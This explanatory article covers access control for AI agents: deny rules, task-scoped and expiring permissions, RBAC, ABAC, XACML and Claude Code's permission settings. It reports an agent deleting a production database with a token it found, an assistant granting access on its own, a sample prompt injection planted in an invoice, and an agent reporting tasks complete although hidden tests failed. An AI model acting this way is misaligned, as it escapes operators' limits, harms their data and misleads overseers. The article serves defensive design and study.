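# Deny rules, task-scoped permissions and expiring access for AI agents

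## What an access rule for an AI agent has to decide

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which data. It usually governs people with accounts and programs whose authors fixed their behaviour in advance. An AI agent, by contrast, is a system built around a language model that takes a goal in ordinary words, chooses its own steps towards it, and carries them out in email accounts, databases or payment systems. The operator, meaning the organisation or person that deploys the agent, often gives it every permission that its user or department might need, regardless of its current task. To restrict this access, the operator can forbid some actions outright, limit the agent to its current task, or make its access expire after a set time.

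Such restrictions supplement or partly replace two established models. Role-based access control (RBAC) gives each requester the permissions attached to its roles. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) allows or denies each request by applying rules to attributes of the requester, the action, the resource and the circumstances.

### From a model's output to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe how that text leads to actions. The host, the ordinary program around the model, gives the model a list of tools with their descriptions. The model outputs a structured request, or tool call, that contains the name of a tool and the values to use, such as a recipient and a message body. The host executes the call and returns the result, and the model continues. Surapani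 and colleagues count as a tool call any request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so a harmless lookup needs authorisation just as a bank transfer does.

Access control can act after the model issues a call and before the call is executed. An enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks the call at that stage. It runs outside the model, so text that misleads the model does not change the check.

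Listing a tool for the model does not determine what the agent may do with it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is a person's explicit consent to a sensitive operation. None of these comes from the model. A tool call shows only that the model selected that step, and it may have done so because of a misreading or a sentence written by a stranger.

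Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether the request may go ahead. Vivek Vuppala, a product leader, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing a workplace assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Without being told to, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. Verifying the tester's identity, however well, would not have determined whether the assistant could grant access.

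### The invoice task

Suppose a finance agent has to read invoice 1042 and email its total to the customer's address on file before 17:00. The agent runs under its department's role, which lets it read every invoice, email anyone and change bank details. The operator never wants any agent to change bank details.

Treat each permission as an action paired with the thing it acts on. Three sets and a period of time then describe the whole arrangement:

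- R, the role ceiling, is the most that the agent may ever hold because of its role: read any invoice, email any address, change any bank details.
- T, the task scope, is what this one job needs: read invoice 1042, email the customer's address on file.
- D, the forbidden set, is what the operator rules out whatever any other rule allows: change any bank details.
- The grant starts at t₀, say 16:30, and ends at t₁, here 17:00.

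What the agent may do at time t is

A(t) = (R ∩ T) − D when t₀ ≤ t < t₁, and nothing at any other time.

R ∩ T contains only what is in both R and T, and the minus sign removes anything in D. The invoices in R include invoice 1042, and the addresses in R include the customer's, so R ∩ T equals T. Subtracting D changes nothing because T contains no bank details. The agent therefore has two permissions until 17:00 and none after that.

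| Tool call | In R? | In T? | In D? | Before 17:00? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1042 | yes | yes | no | yes | allow |
| Email the total to the address on file | yes | yes | no | yes | allow |
| Read invoice 1043 | yes | no | no | yes | refuse |
| Email the total to another address | yes | no | no | yes | refuse |
| Change the customer's bank details | yes | no | yes | yes | refuse |
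| Email the total to the address on file, at 17:05 | yes | yes | no | no | refuse |

The role alone would allow all six calls.

D has no effect on this job, but it matters when T is wrong. A person has to write T, or a program has to derive it from the user's request, and a vaguer request ("sort out this customer's payment and send the total") could easily produce a T that includes bank details. R would allow access to them, and only D would refuse it. R would also block access if a mistaken T included something the finance department never had, such as medical records. Giving a permission that the task does not need is an over-grant. An under-grant is the opposite mistake. For example, if T omitted the email, the agent could not finish.

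"The address on file" must come from the company's own customer record, through a lookup that the operator trusts. If the agent could take the address from the text of the invoice, whoever wrote that text could set part of T. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that a document may supply facts for a decision without gaining any power to authorise one.

The formula also leaves out the content of messages, so an agent that sends the wrong total to the right address stays within A(t). An enforcement point could check the content too, but T would then have to describe permissible messages, which is much harder than naming an address.

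### Least privilege and complete mediation

The ideas behind this notation are about fifty years old. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. The job here is one invoice and one email, but a role covers everything a department does in a year, so R by itself falls well short of the principle.

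Their principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A host that checked the finance agent only once, at 16:30, and allowed its later calls without checking again would still send the email at 17:05.

Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that access decisions should rest on what a policy permits, with refusal as the default (default deny). They reasoned that a forgotten permission makes the system refuse something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a forgotten prohibition makes it allow something harmful, which nobody notices in normal use. A policy with only D would therefore depend on the operator having thought of every necessary prohibition. In the formula, T supplies the default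 deny, and D is an explicit deny, a rule that holds even where another rule allows the action.

Agents make both principles harder to apply, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Least privilege depends on knowing what the job requires, but an agent can often reach the same goal in several ways that need different permissions. The finance agent might read the total straight from the invoice, or upload the invoice to an outside text-extraction service, which discloses a customer's data to another company. A T that fits one plan does not fit the other. Complete mediation is harder because one call can set off effects in other tools and services that the original check does not cover.

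### An error with no attacker

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Information Age and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported the account that the founder, Jer Crane, gave in his posts. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent used an API token that it had found in a file unrelated to its work. An API token is a string of characters that a program presents to show that it has permission to act.

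According to Crane's post, quoted in The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove custom web domains. Crane had not known that it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, including deletion. Railway's account agrees on the essentials. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that the API carried it out as it would have for any deployment script. The token was long-lived and had account scope, the widest that Railway offers. He concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. The customer and the supplier each had reason to blame the other, so their agreement about the permissions is good evidence.

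In the notation, R was the whole account, and Railway's interface checked the call only against R. T existed only as the instruction the agent was working from. The token did not expire soon enough to matter. For D, Crane says he had put explicit safety rules into the agent's project configuration, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that any component outside the model enforced them, so they were probably only advice to the model. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That fairly describes what he intended, but an interface that checks only the token cannot distinguish a token the agent was given from one it found.

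The right scope may not have existed, though Abdelwahab says it did. The narrower tokens he lists are limited by location, to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an outside application to act for them. A token limited to the project's production environment would have seemed sensible for managing live domains, but it might still have let the agent delete the production volume. The domain work called for a limit on the kind of action, though an explicit rule against deleting volumes would also have worked.

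Railway recovered the data. It also changed its interface so that a deletion can be undone for 48 hours (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). That makes the same mistake much less harmful, but it does not reduce what such a token can do.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession". Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quoted it at length. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science rightly cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the current conversation. The confession is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted. The deletion succeeded because the token's scope allowed it.

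### Authority that someone else steers

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack works because language models take in everything as text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. An attacker might write in the remarks field of invoice 1042 that the reader should first forward all unpaid invoices to an outside address. If the model complies, an agent with all of R can read and send every one of those invoices. An agent with only A(t) makes the same calls, but the enforcement point refuses them.

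The confused deputy, a trusted program that someone steers into using its authority on their behalf, is an older problem and does not require a model. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A user of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. University lecture slides with the same title explain that the compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which it had to update, while ordinary users did not. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, then let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler held authority from both the user and the system, and the check did not distinguish which of them it was using.

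Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. An agent can also be a confused deputy without any hidden text. For example, a colleague from marketing who has no right to see invoices might openly ask the finance agent for the total of invoice 1043. If the operator's software builds T from whatever the requester asks for, T will contain invoice 1043, which is also in R and not in D, so the formula will wrongly allow access. To prevent this, T has to be a part of the requester's own authority, which is how Zhou and Zhang define a grant.

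D does not depend on the requester in this way. A call to change bank details might come from the model's misreading, from a remark in an invoice or from a colleague who has no right to change them. The enforcement point refuses any such call without having to work out where it came from. Vuppala recommends that the application receiving the call also refuse it, regardless of what prompted it.

### What AgentDojo measures

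A test of access restrictions has to measure both whether they stop injections and whether the agent can still do its work, since a restriction that stops injections by stopping all work is useless. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures both in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

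In each case the agent works on the user's task with real tool calls, and some of the data that it reads contains the attacker's instruction. Ordinary code then inspects the state of the simulated accounts to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, since an injection that diverts the agent might divert the judge as well. They report three figures:

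- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

An enforcement point that refused every call would reduce the attack success rate to zero but ruin the other two measures. Granting too little access therefore tends to show up as lower benign utility. The models in the 2024 paper are long out of date, but its set-up is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four settings.

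Over-grants are harder to see in AgentDojo's scores. Every security case has an attacker, so the attack figures exclude errors like the one at PocketOS, and an excess permission affects them only if one of the planted instructions exploits it. A finance agent that could change bank details but encountered no injected instruction to do so would score the same as one that could not. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to count the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occur.

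## What role-based and attribute-based access control can express

The role ceiling R is the most familiar part of A(t) in practice. Researchers had also worked on the task scope T, the forbidden set D and the end time by 2001, mostly with human staff in mind, so these parts alone do not show that agents need a permission model of their own.

### Users, roles and sessions

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, build RBAC from users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission approves one kind of access to one or more objects. It can be as narrow as reading a particular file or as wide as reading every file in a department. A role stands for a job function. An administrator assigns permissions to roles and users to roles, so a user gets a permission only by holding a role that has it. To do any work, the user opens a session and activates some of those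 roles. The session then has the union of their permissions:

P(s) = P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the roles active in session s. Sessions let users practise least privilege, because someone with a powerful role can leave it inactive for most of the day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted vendors to agree on what RBAC meant. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) made these same elements its required core. NIST says its RBAC model became an American standard in 2004. Both papers define a user as a human being "for simplicity", but note that autonomous agents could also be users.

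The proposed standard adds separation of duty, which stops one person from holding enough authority to commit fraud alone. The static form specifies a set of roles and a number n, and nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. A company could apply it to the four roles that make up purchasing, with n = 3. The dynamic form lets someone hold the conflicting roles but not activate n of them in the same session.

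Ferraiolo and colleagues explain that organisations give the separated tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, so that fraud requires collusion. Two agents built on the same model may not be as independent as two such people. If one agent prepares a payment and the other approves it, and both read the same invoice, a sentence planted there by an attacker could mislead them both.

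### The invoice task as a role

Roles can express the invoice task quite exactly. An administrator creates a role called invoice-1042 with permission only to read that invoice and email the customer's address on file. The finance agent's session activates only this role, so it can't read invoice 1043, email another address or change bank details.

The deadline requires more than the base model, in which a session ends when the user ends it. Sandhu and colleagues mention systems that close inactive sessions automatically, and they class this as a constraint, an extra condition that an advanced version of the model can impose. A 17:00 cut-off would also be a constraint.

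The weak point is that the base RBAC model leaves the choice of active roles entirely to the user. If the agent's account also belongs to the department's role and the agent can activate roles itself, a planted instruction could mislead it into activating that role and gaining all its permissions. Dynamic separation of duty would stop the agent from having both roles active at once, but it could still deactivate the invoice-1042 role and activate the department's. To hold the agent to its task, the operator has to remove its account from the department's role, or have the host choose the active roles without letting the model influence the choice.

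### An exception does not survive the next grant

Leaving a permission out of one role does not forbid the action, because another role can still grant it. Suppose the operator builds a separate role for finance agents and leaves out the permission to change bank details. Six months later, a colleague adds the agent's account to a supplier-onboarding role that grants this permission. The agent can now change bank details whenever both roles are active, and nobody has broken a rule. The agent's permissions are the union of those in its active roles, so adding a role can never take a permission away.

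In Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across many machines, permissions are "purely additive (there are no 'deny' rules)", according to its *Using RBAC Authorization*. An administrator can express "read invoice 1042" by limiting a role to that one named object. "Everything except bank details" is harder to express, because the administrator has to list every permitted kind of resource. A wildcard would cover all kinds, including bank details and any kinds added later.

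In Kubernetes, an exception to the access a role grants has to come from outside the role system. Kubernetes' *Authorization* describes a chain of authorisers, components that each approve a request, deny it or return no opinion. The server consults them in order and stops at the first approval or denial. If none approves or denies the request, the server refuses it. The RBAC authoriser can approve but never deny, so an operator who wants to prohibit something must place another authoriser ahead of it, typically a webhook, which is an outside service the server calls over the network. If the webhook came after RBAC, it would never receive requests that a role had already approved.

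Even a correctly placed prohibition can fail to block a request. The operator must choose what the server does when the outside webhook service fails to answer. With the setting Deny, the server refuses the request. With NoOpinion, it moves on to the next authoriser, and a role may then approve a request the webhook was meant to block. Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass both the roles and the webhook, and Kubernetes advises administrators not to add users to it.

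RBAC as a whole can still forbid some things. Sandhu and colleagues considered "negative permissions" but chose to model denial as a constraint instead. Ferraiolo and colleagues also left negative permissions out of the proposed standard, but they allow an implementation to add them. An operator whose product supports such constraints could bar agents' accounts from any role that includes changing bank details. The colleague's attempt to add the onboarding role would then fail immediately, which is arguably better than a refusal months later because a person is there to see the conflict and resolve it.

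Sandhu and colleagues warn that such a constraint breaks down if two permissions allow the same operation, or if one individual has two user identifiers. For example, a constraint on "change bank details" is ineffective if "edit customer record" also allows changes to the account number. Similarly, an agent that runs under one account in the email system and another in the finance system counts as two users under the constraint.

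### Fifteen permissions, 32,767 sets

The invoice-1042 role covers only one invoice, so a department whose agents handle 200 invoices a day would create 200 roles a day, or 50,000 in a year of 250 working days. Sandhu and colleagues considered it a formidable task to manage even the hundreds or thousands of roles in a large system.

This growth is usually called role explosion. A role can include or omit each of n permissions, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty roles. Three permissions allow 7 roles, fifteen allow 32,767, and each further permission roughly doubles the total. If "read invoice" becomes a separate permission for each of 10,000 invoices, n is at least 10,000.

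These numbers count every set of permissions that a task could conceivably need, and most of those sets will never come up. An operator also doesn't need a separate role for each set. A session has the combined permissions of its active roles, so fifteen roles with one permission each can produce all 32,767 sets, depending on which roles the session activates. This avoids a role explosion, but a person or program must then choose the right combination for every task, and role-based access control includes no method for making that choice.

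### Why coarse roles suited people

Coarse roles were a reasonable compromise for human staff. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found that a role's permissions change slowly compared with its membership. People join, leave and move, while a cashier's work stays much the same. With roles, an administrator can move an employee by removing the old role and assigning the new one. Without them, the administrator has to find and withdraw each old permission. Assigning people to existing roles also takes less technical skill than designing the roles, so more staff can do it. NIST credits its RBAC research with saving industry an estimated $1.1 billion, based on an economic analysis that the Research Triangle Institute prepared for the agency.

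Ferraiolo and colleagues write that permissions should not outlast the duty that requires them, an idea they call timely revocation of trust. They add that organisations had generally ignored it "for reasons of expediency".

Employers could tolerate roles that granted more access than a task needed, partly because employees' own judgement and fear of consequences did much to limit how they used it. A clerk with access to every invoice opens the ones the job requires, would probably query an odd request in a remarks field, and can lose the job for abusing the access. An agent may do the same job well most of the time, but it works faster, it has no job to lose, and text that it reads can redirect it. Roles also saved administrative work because employees' access needs were stable, whereas an agent's needs change with every request.

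### The invoice task in attributes

NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC for US federal agencies. The definition does not restrict the attributes of a requester, an object or the environment to lasting facts such as a job title, so the number of the current task and the time of day can also be attributes.

Suppose the finance system keeps a record of each job that it gives to an agent, with the invoice number, a start time and an end time. Three rules then cover the invoice task:

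| Effect | Action | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | read an invoice | the requester's role is finance agent; the invoice is the one in the task record; the time is within the task's start and end |
| Permit | send an email | the requester's role is finance agent; the recipient is the address on file for that invoice's customer; the time is within the task's start and end |
| Deny | change bank details | the requester is an agent |

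The two permit rules combine R, T and the time limit, because a request must meet every condition in a rule. The deny rule is D. For each new invoice, the finance system creates a task record without changing the rules, so 50,000 jobs a year need 50,000 records but only three rules. The role remains as one attribute among several.

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results applies to time conditions in current software. By default, Kubernetes reuses an outside authoriser's approval for five minutes. An enforcement point with the same setting could get approval for the email at 16:58 and still let an identical one through at 17:02. An operator who wants access to end at 17:00 has to shorten that period or turn off the reuse.

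### When two rules disagree

When a policy can contain both permissions and denials, somebody has to decide which prevails. In XACML, a policy language published by the standards body OASIS, the policy writer makes this choice explicitly by naming a combining algorithm, a procedure that turns the results of several rules into one decision. The most recent finished version of the standard is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017).

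Two rules can conflict. For example, rule A permits anyone with the finance role to change a customer's bank details, and rule B denies that action to any agent. If an agent with the finance role asks to change the details, both rules apply.

| Combining algorithm | A listed first | B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | refuse | refuse |
| Permit-overrides | allow | allow |
| First-applicable | allow | refuse |

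Only deny-overrides gives D the meaning it has in A(t). Under first-applicable, moving rule A to the top of the file removes the prohibition, even if its text is unchanged. The Kubernetes chain behaves similarly, so the position of the denying authoriser matters greatly there. Permit-overrides is useful when, for example, a hospital wants an emergency permission to prevail over ordinary restrictions, but it is the wrong choice for a rule that must hold whatever else the policy permits. In Cedar, a newer policy language, a matching prohibition always wins, so policy writers don't have to choose how rules combine.

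The permit-overrides algorithm checks for outcomes in a fixed order, according to *Combining algorithms*, documentation from the XACML vendor Axiomatics. If any rule permits the request, the result is Permit; failing that, any error makes it Indeterminate; failing that, any deny makes it Deny; otherwise it is Not Applicable. A permit therefore wins even when the system could not evaluate the denying rule, perhaps because it did not know whether the requester was an agent. Not Applicable is not a refusal, so to get default deny the operator has to make sure that the enforcement point treats it as one, or add a final rule that denies everything else.

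Policy authors can easily get such details wrong. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson criticise the XACML standard for defining its behaviour in English prose, which can be misread, and they define it in a formal logic instead. They also list a fourth standard algorithm, only-one-applicable, which produces an error if more than one policy applies. OASIS has removed it from its draft of version 4.0.

### Tasks and clocks before ABAC

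RBAC's designers knew that roles do not control the order in which work is done. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase requisition, which must go through several steps before it can become a purchase order. They placed control over such sequences outside RBAC and suggested building it on top, with task-based authorisation as one possible approach.

Thomas and Sandhu developed that approach in 1997 as task-based authorisation controls. In their model, a permission becomes usable when the step that needs it begins, and lapses when the step ends or its holder has used it a set number of times. In the invoice task, the permission to email would become active only after the agent had read the invoice, and would lapse after one message. A(t) is looser because it lets the agent send the customer the same total fifty times before 17:00.

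Temporal RBAC, a model Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari described in 2001, makes roles available and unavailable on a schedule and lets a change in one role trigger a change in another. A night-shift role could be available from 22:00 to 06:00 without an administrator switching it on or off. The same mechanism could make the invoice-1042 role available from 16:30 to 17:00.

Temporal RBAC and task-based authorisation already included much of what people now propose for agents. They fit agents less well because they rely on someone knowing the pattern of work beforehand. Temporal RBAC works best when access is needed at recurring hours. Task-based authorisation follows a workflow whose steps the application's designers have defined, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it works and may reach the same result through different steps next time.

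### Do agents need a new model?

ABAC can already express most of what these agent permissions require. It can state denial, task and time in three short rules, and a counter attribute would add the limit of one email. Surapani and colleagues do not claim new principles for agents, but they consider this combination of circumstances new: planners that behave probabilistically, several parties whose authority applies, tools that the agent discovers at runtime, and decisions that untrusted content can influence.

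They also cite an opposing argument by Tallam that the way authority spreads through a chain of agents is a property of the whole workflow, which role or attribute checks at each endpoint cannot capture. The argument has some merit. An orchestrating agent may pass a helper only part of the user's request, and the helper may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The endpoint cannot evaluate attributes it never receives, though the rule language could have handled them if they had arrived.

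Combined actions raise a similar difficulty. An agent might read 500 invoices, each under a valid permission, and send out a summary that nobody would have approved. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such accumulation among the main unresolved gaps. An ABAC rule could use the number of invoices read so far if a trustworthy component keeps the count.

ABAC depends on its attributes being true. A company can look up a person's department or a file's owner in a directory or database, but it often has no such source for the current task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" has expressed a goal, but not in a form a machine can check. A check would need what they call an authorization envelope, a structured statement of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation. They regard turning the user's request into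 an envelope as an unsolved problem, and note that there is no widely adopted vocabulary for recording the purposes people have approved.

The agent is the worst choice to set the limits on its own permissions, because a planted instruction that changes its goal will also change how it describes that goal. A rule that relies on the agent's description will then permit the attacker's task.

A business system is a much better source where one exists. If a clerk assigns invoice 1042 to the agent by pressing a button in the finance software, the software can identify the invoice, customer and deadline without a language model. Many routine jobs could work like this. But an operator who can specify every job this precisely might not need an agent, and no button would cover a request like "sort out this customer's payment".

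The remaining option is to derive the task from the user's words. A separate program, possibly with a model of its own, could read the request before the agent opens any document, so that nothing in the invoice can influence the result. But the program would have to decide with little information. If invoice 1042 refers to a credit note that reduces the total, the agent needs a document that the envelope does not include. It must then stop, send the wrong total or ask for more access. Whoever handles that request must again decide what access the task needs, relying mainly on the agent's explanation.

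There is a strong case for new tools to produce, check and transmit descriptions of tasks, but little case for a new model of access control. A proposal for agents therefore deserves credit mainly for how it handles those descriptions, and much less for a new syntax for rules that XACML could already express.

### Roles as an outer limit

If task descriptions are unreliable, it makes sense to also limit access with something that does not depend on them. The intersection R ∩ T does this by allowing a request only if both the role and the task scope permit it. This idea has a precedent in the RBAC literature. Sandhu and colleagues describe systems that combine roles with two older kinds of control, security labels and permissions set by owners, and grant a request only if all of them allow it.

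Roles also let different people control different things. Sandhu and colleagues consider constraints most valuable when a company has spread administration across many people, because a chief security officer can set limits that other administrators cannot exceed. The person or program that writes T for an agent is in effect another administrator, making new grants hastily, one for every request. The security officer can review one role, but not thousands of these grants a week.

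An agent's permissions are easier to review with roles. If the enforcement point works, an auditor can read the list of permissions in R and know the worst that the agent could do. With attribute rules alone, the worst case depends on every task record, customer record and clock value that might arise. Some role systems don't make such a list easy to obtain, however. Ferraiolo and colleagues left looking up a role's permissions out of the required core because many well-accepted products didn't support it.

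None of this justifies reusing the department's role for an agent. That role lets its holders change bank details because some employee has to, but no finance agent ever should. A role made for agents would omit that permission, and the operator would still want D in case somebody later adds the agent's account to supplier onboarding.

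## Claude Code: rules that deny, ask or allow

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a developer's terminal, where it reads and edits files, runs shell commands and calls outside services. Its permission rules follow XACML's deny-overrides principle, so they work well for defining the forbidden set D. They can define the task scope T only roughly, and they cannot include a deadline.

### The order of the checks

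Each rule belongs to one of three lists and names a tool, often with a pattern that narrows it to certain files, web domains or shell commands. A deny rule blocks a matching call, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one, so an operator who denies a whole category of actions cannot use an allow rule to exempt one of them.

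Suppose the finance system from the invoice task offers Claude Code three tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents). The operator writes three rules:

| List | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deny | `mcp__finance__change_bank_details` |
| Ask | `mcp__finance__send_email` |
| Allow | `mcp__finance__read_invoice` |

The agent first calls the reading tool for invoice 1042. Only the allow rule matches, so the call runs. Next it calls the email tool with the total. The ask rule matches, so Claude Code prompts the user, and would do so even if another rule allowed every finance tool. If a remark in the invoice led the model to try to change the customer's bank details, the deny rule would block the call. The model would probably never attempt it, though, because the rule names a whole tool and Claude Code therefore removes that tool from the model's context.

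These rules also let the agent read invoice 1043. In a settings file, a rule can name an MCP tool but not the values passed to it, and Claude Code skips any rule that includes them. An operator can pass a more detailed deny rule when starting Claude Code, which could block invoice 1043 but could not block every invoice except 1042.

To limit the agent to one invoice, the operator could build a tool that returns only the invoice for the current job. The operator could also write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each call. A hook can check the invoice number and the time, and refuse a call that an allow rule would permit, but it can't permit a call that a deny rule blocks. The operator can therefore enforce T and the 17:00 deadline in Claude Code, but has to supply both the code and a trustworthy description of the task.

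### Calls that no rule matches

If no rule matches, the result depends on the session's permission mode. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists six:

| Mode | What happens to an unmatched call |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user, except about most reading |
| acceptEdits | It allows file edits in the working directory and asks about most other changes |
| plan | It lets the agent explore but not edit source files |
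| auto | A classifier, which is itself a language model, decides |
| dontAsk | It refuses |
| bypassPermissions | It allows nearly everything |

Only dontAsk mode denies calls by default, and even then a built-in set of read-only commands runs unless the operator writes a rule against them. Developers who build agents on Anthropic's toolkit can also supply a function that decides any calls still unresolved, but Anthropic notes that dontAsk denies those calls without running the function.

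Deny rules hold in every mode, including bypassPermissions, where they are almost the only restriction left. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions, although the documentation recommends it only for isolated environments.

### Rules from several settings files

An organisation, a project and an individual user can each have a settings file, and the user can keep another for a single project. For most settings, one file's value replaces another's. Permission rules from all the files are combined, and a deny rule in any file blocks the calls it matches even if another file allows them. A deny rule therefore still applies if a colleague later adds a permission for the same call, whereas leaving a permission out of a role gives no such protection.

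A project's settings file usually comes with its code, so a stranger may have written it. Claude Code ignores the allow rules in such a file until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the deny and ask rules regardless, because they only restrict what the agent can do.

An administrator can place managed settings above all these files. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains the main locks:

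- Claude Code can ignore every permission rule that does not come from the administrator. This removes developers' own deny rules as well as their allow rules.
- The administrator can disable bypassPermissions and auto mode.
- The administrator can fix which network domains and files are open to shell commands in the sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces.

By default, managed settings also keep deny rules in force against mods, extensions that a developer can install to approve calls.

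An administrator can still fail to apply the intended policy. Managed settings can reach a machine by four routes, and by default Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source and ignores nearly everything in the rest. It doesn't warn about the sources it skips, although a status command lists them. Claude Code might therefore ignore a prohibition that a security team put on every laptop because a colleague set a policy in Anthropic's web console. If a settings file has a syntax error, Claude Code reports it but ignores the whole file, so a missing comma can remove every prohibition in it.

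Developers with administrator rights on their own machines can edit the managed file. Its settings apply only to Claude Code, so a rule that must cover every program belongs in the finance system.

### How long an approval lasts

Claude Code limits some approvals to a single action or session and keeps others indefinitely:

| Approval | When it ends |
|---|---|
| "Yes" to one prompt | After that action |
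| A lasting "yes" to file edits | When the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a shell command or web domain | When somebody deletes the saved rule |
| An allow rule given as a start-up option | When the session ends |
| An allow rule in a settings file | When somebody deletes it |

None of these approvals has a time limit, and a session can last much longer than a task. Anthropic mentions sessions that stay open for weeks. If the user approved the email tool for the whole session at 16:30, that approval would still hold at 17:05.

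The durations seem to be the wrong way round. Approval for a shell command persists into every later session in the same repository, even though the command may affect systems that have no undo. Approval for edits lapses with the session, although version control can usually reverse an edit to source code. The saved shell rule covers only what the prompt displayed, which limits the damage. But users also write their own rules, which accumulate as standing access. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

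A user can withdraw access by deleting a rule through the permissions menu, and the change applies from the next tool call. An administrator's change on Anthropic's servers takes longer, because running sessions check for updates only once an hour.

### Instructions in a text file

Many projects also have a file called CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for the model. An instruction such as "never change bank details" may affect what the model tries to do, but it does not change what Claude Code allows, because the program enforces its permission rules and not the instructions in this file.

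In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested what such a file does on its own, with the vendors' permission prompts turned off. Dhuri, an independent researcher, deposited the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the first run. The file had 278 words, mostly about writing secure code for payments and health care. Four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked through small repositories with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri scored the code with tests that the agents could not see.

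Dhuri's checkers found no real security bugs in any condition, so the file had none to prevent. But the file lowered Codex CLI's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. It included an instruction to require a key from the caller in any request handler that might be retried, so that repeating a request would not repeat its effect. Codex CLI added this requirement where it was not part of the task. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI reported the task complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Dhuri concedes that the instruction's wording supports Codex CLI's reading. A permission rule can also be badly worded, but it has the same effect whichever model the agent uses.

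In the security part, three of the agents had chances to do something forbidden. Dhuri tested four situations: a refused endpoint, a destructive administrative route, a planted instruction and a recommendation to install an invented package. Dhuri added one line to the rules file for each situation. For the first three, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that used no model and checked requests to a simulated service against a fixed list of forbidden requests.

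Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without this gate, but by mistake the run script ran them only with it. Dhuri found the error on 12 November, after the experiment had ended, and discloses it in the abstract. The error removed the most important comparison, so the data cannot show how often agents would have crossed a boundary with only the rules file to stop them.

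| Condition | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | The gate blocked every request |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | The gate blocked every request |
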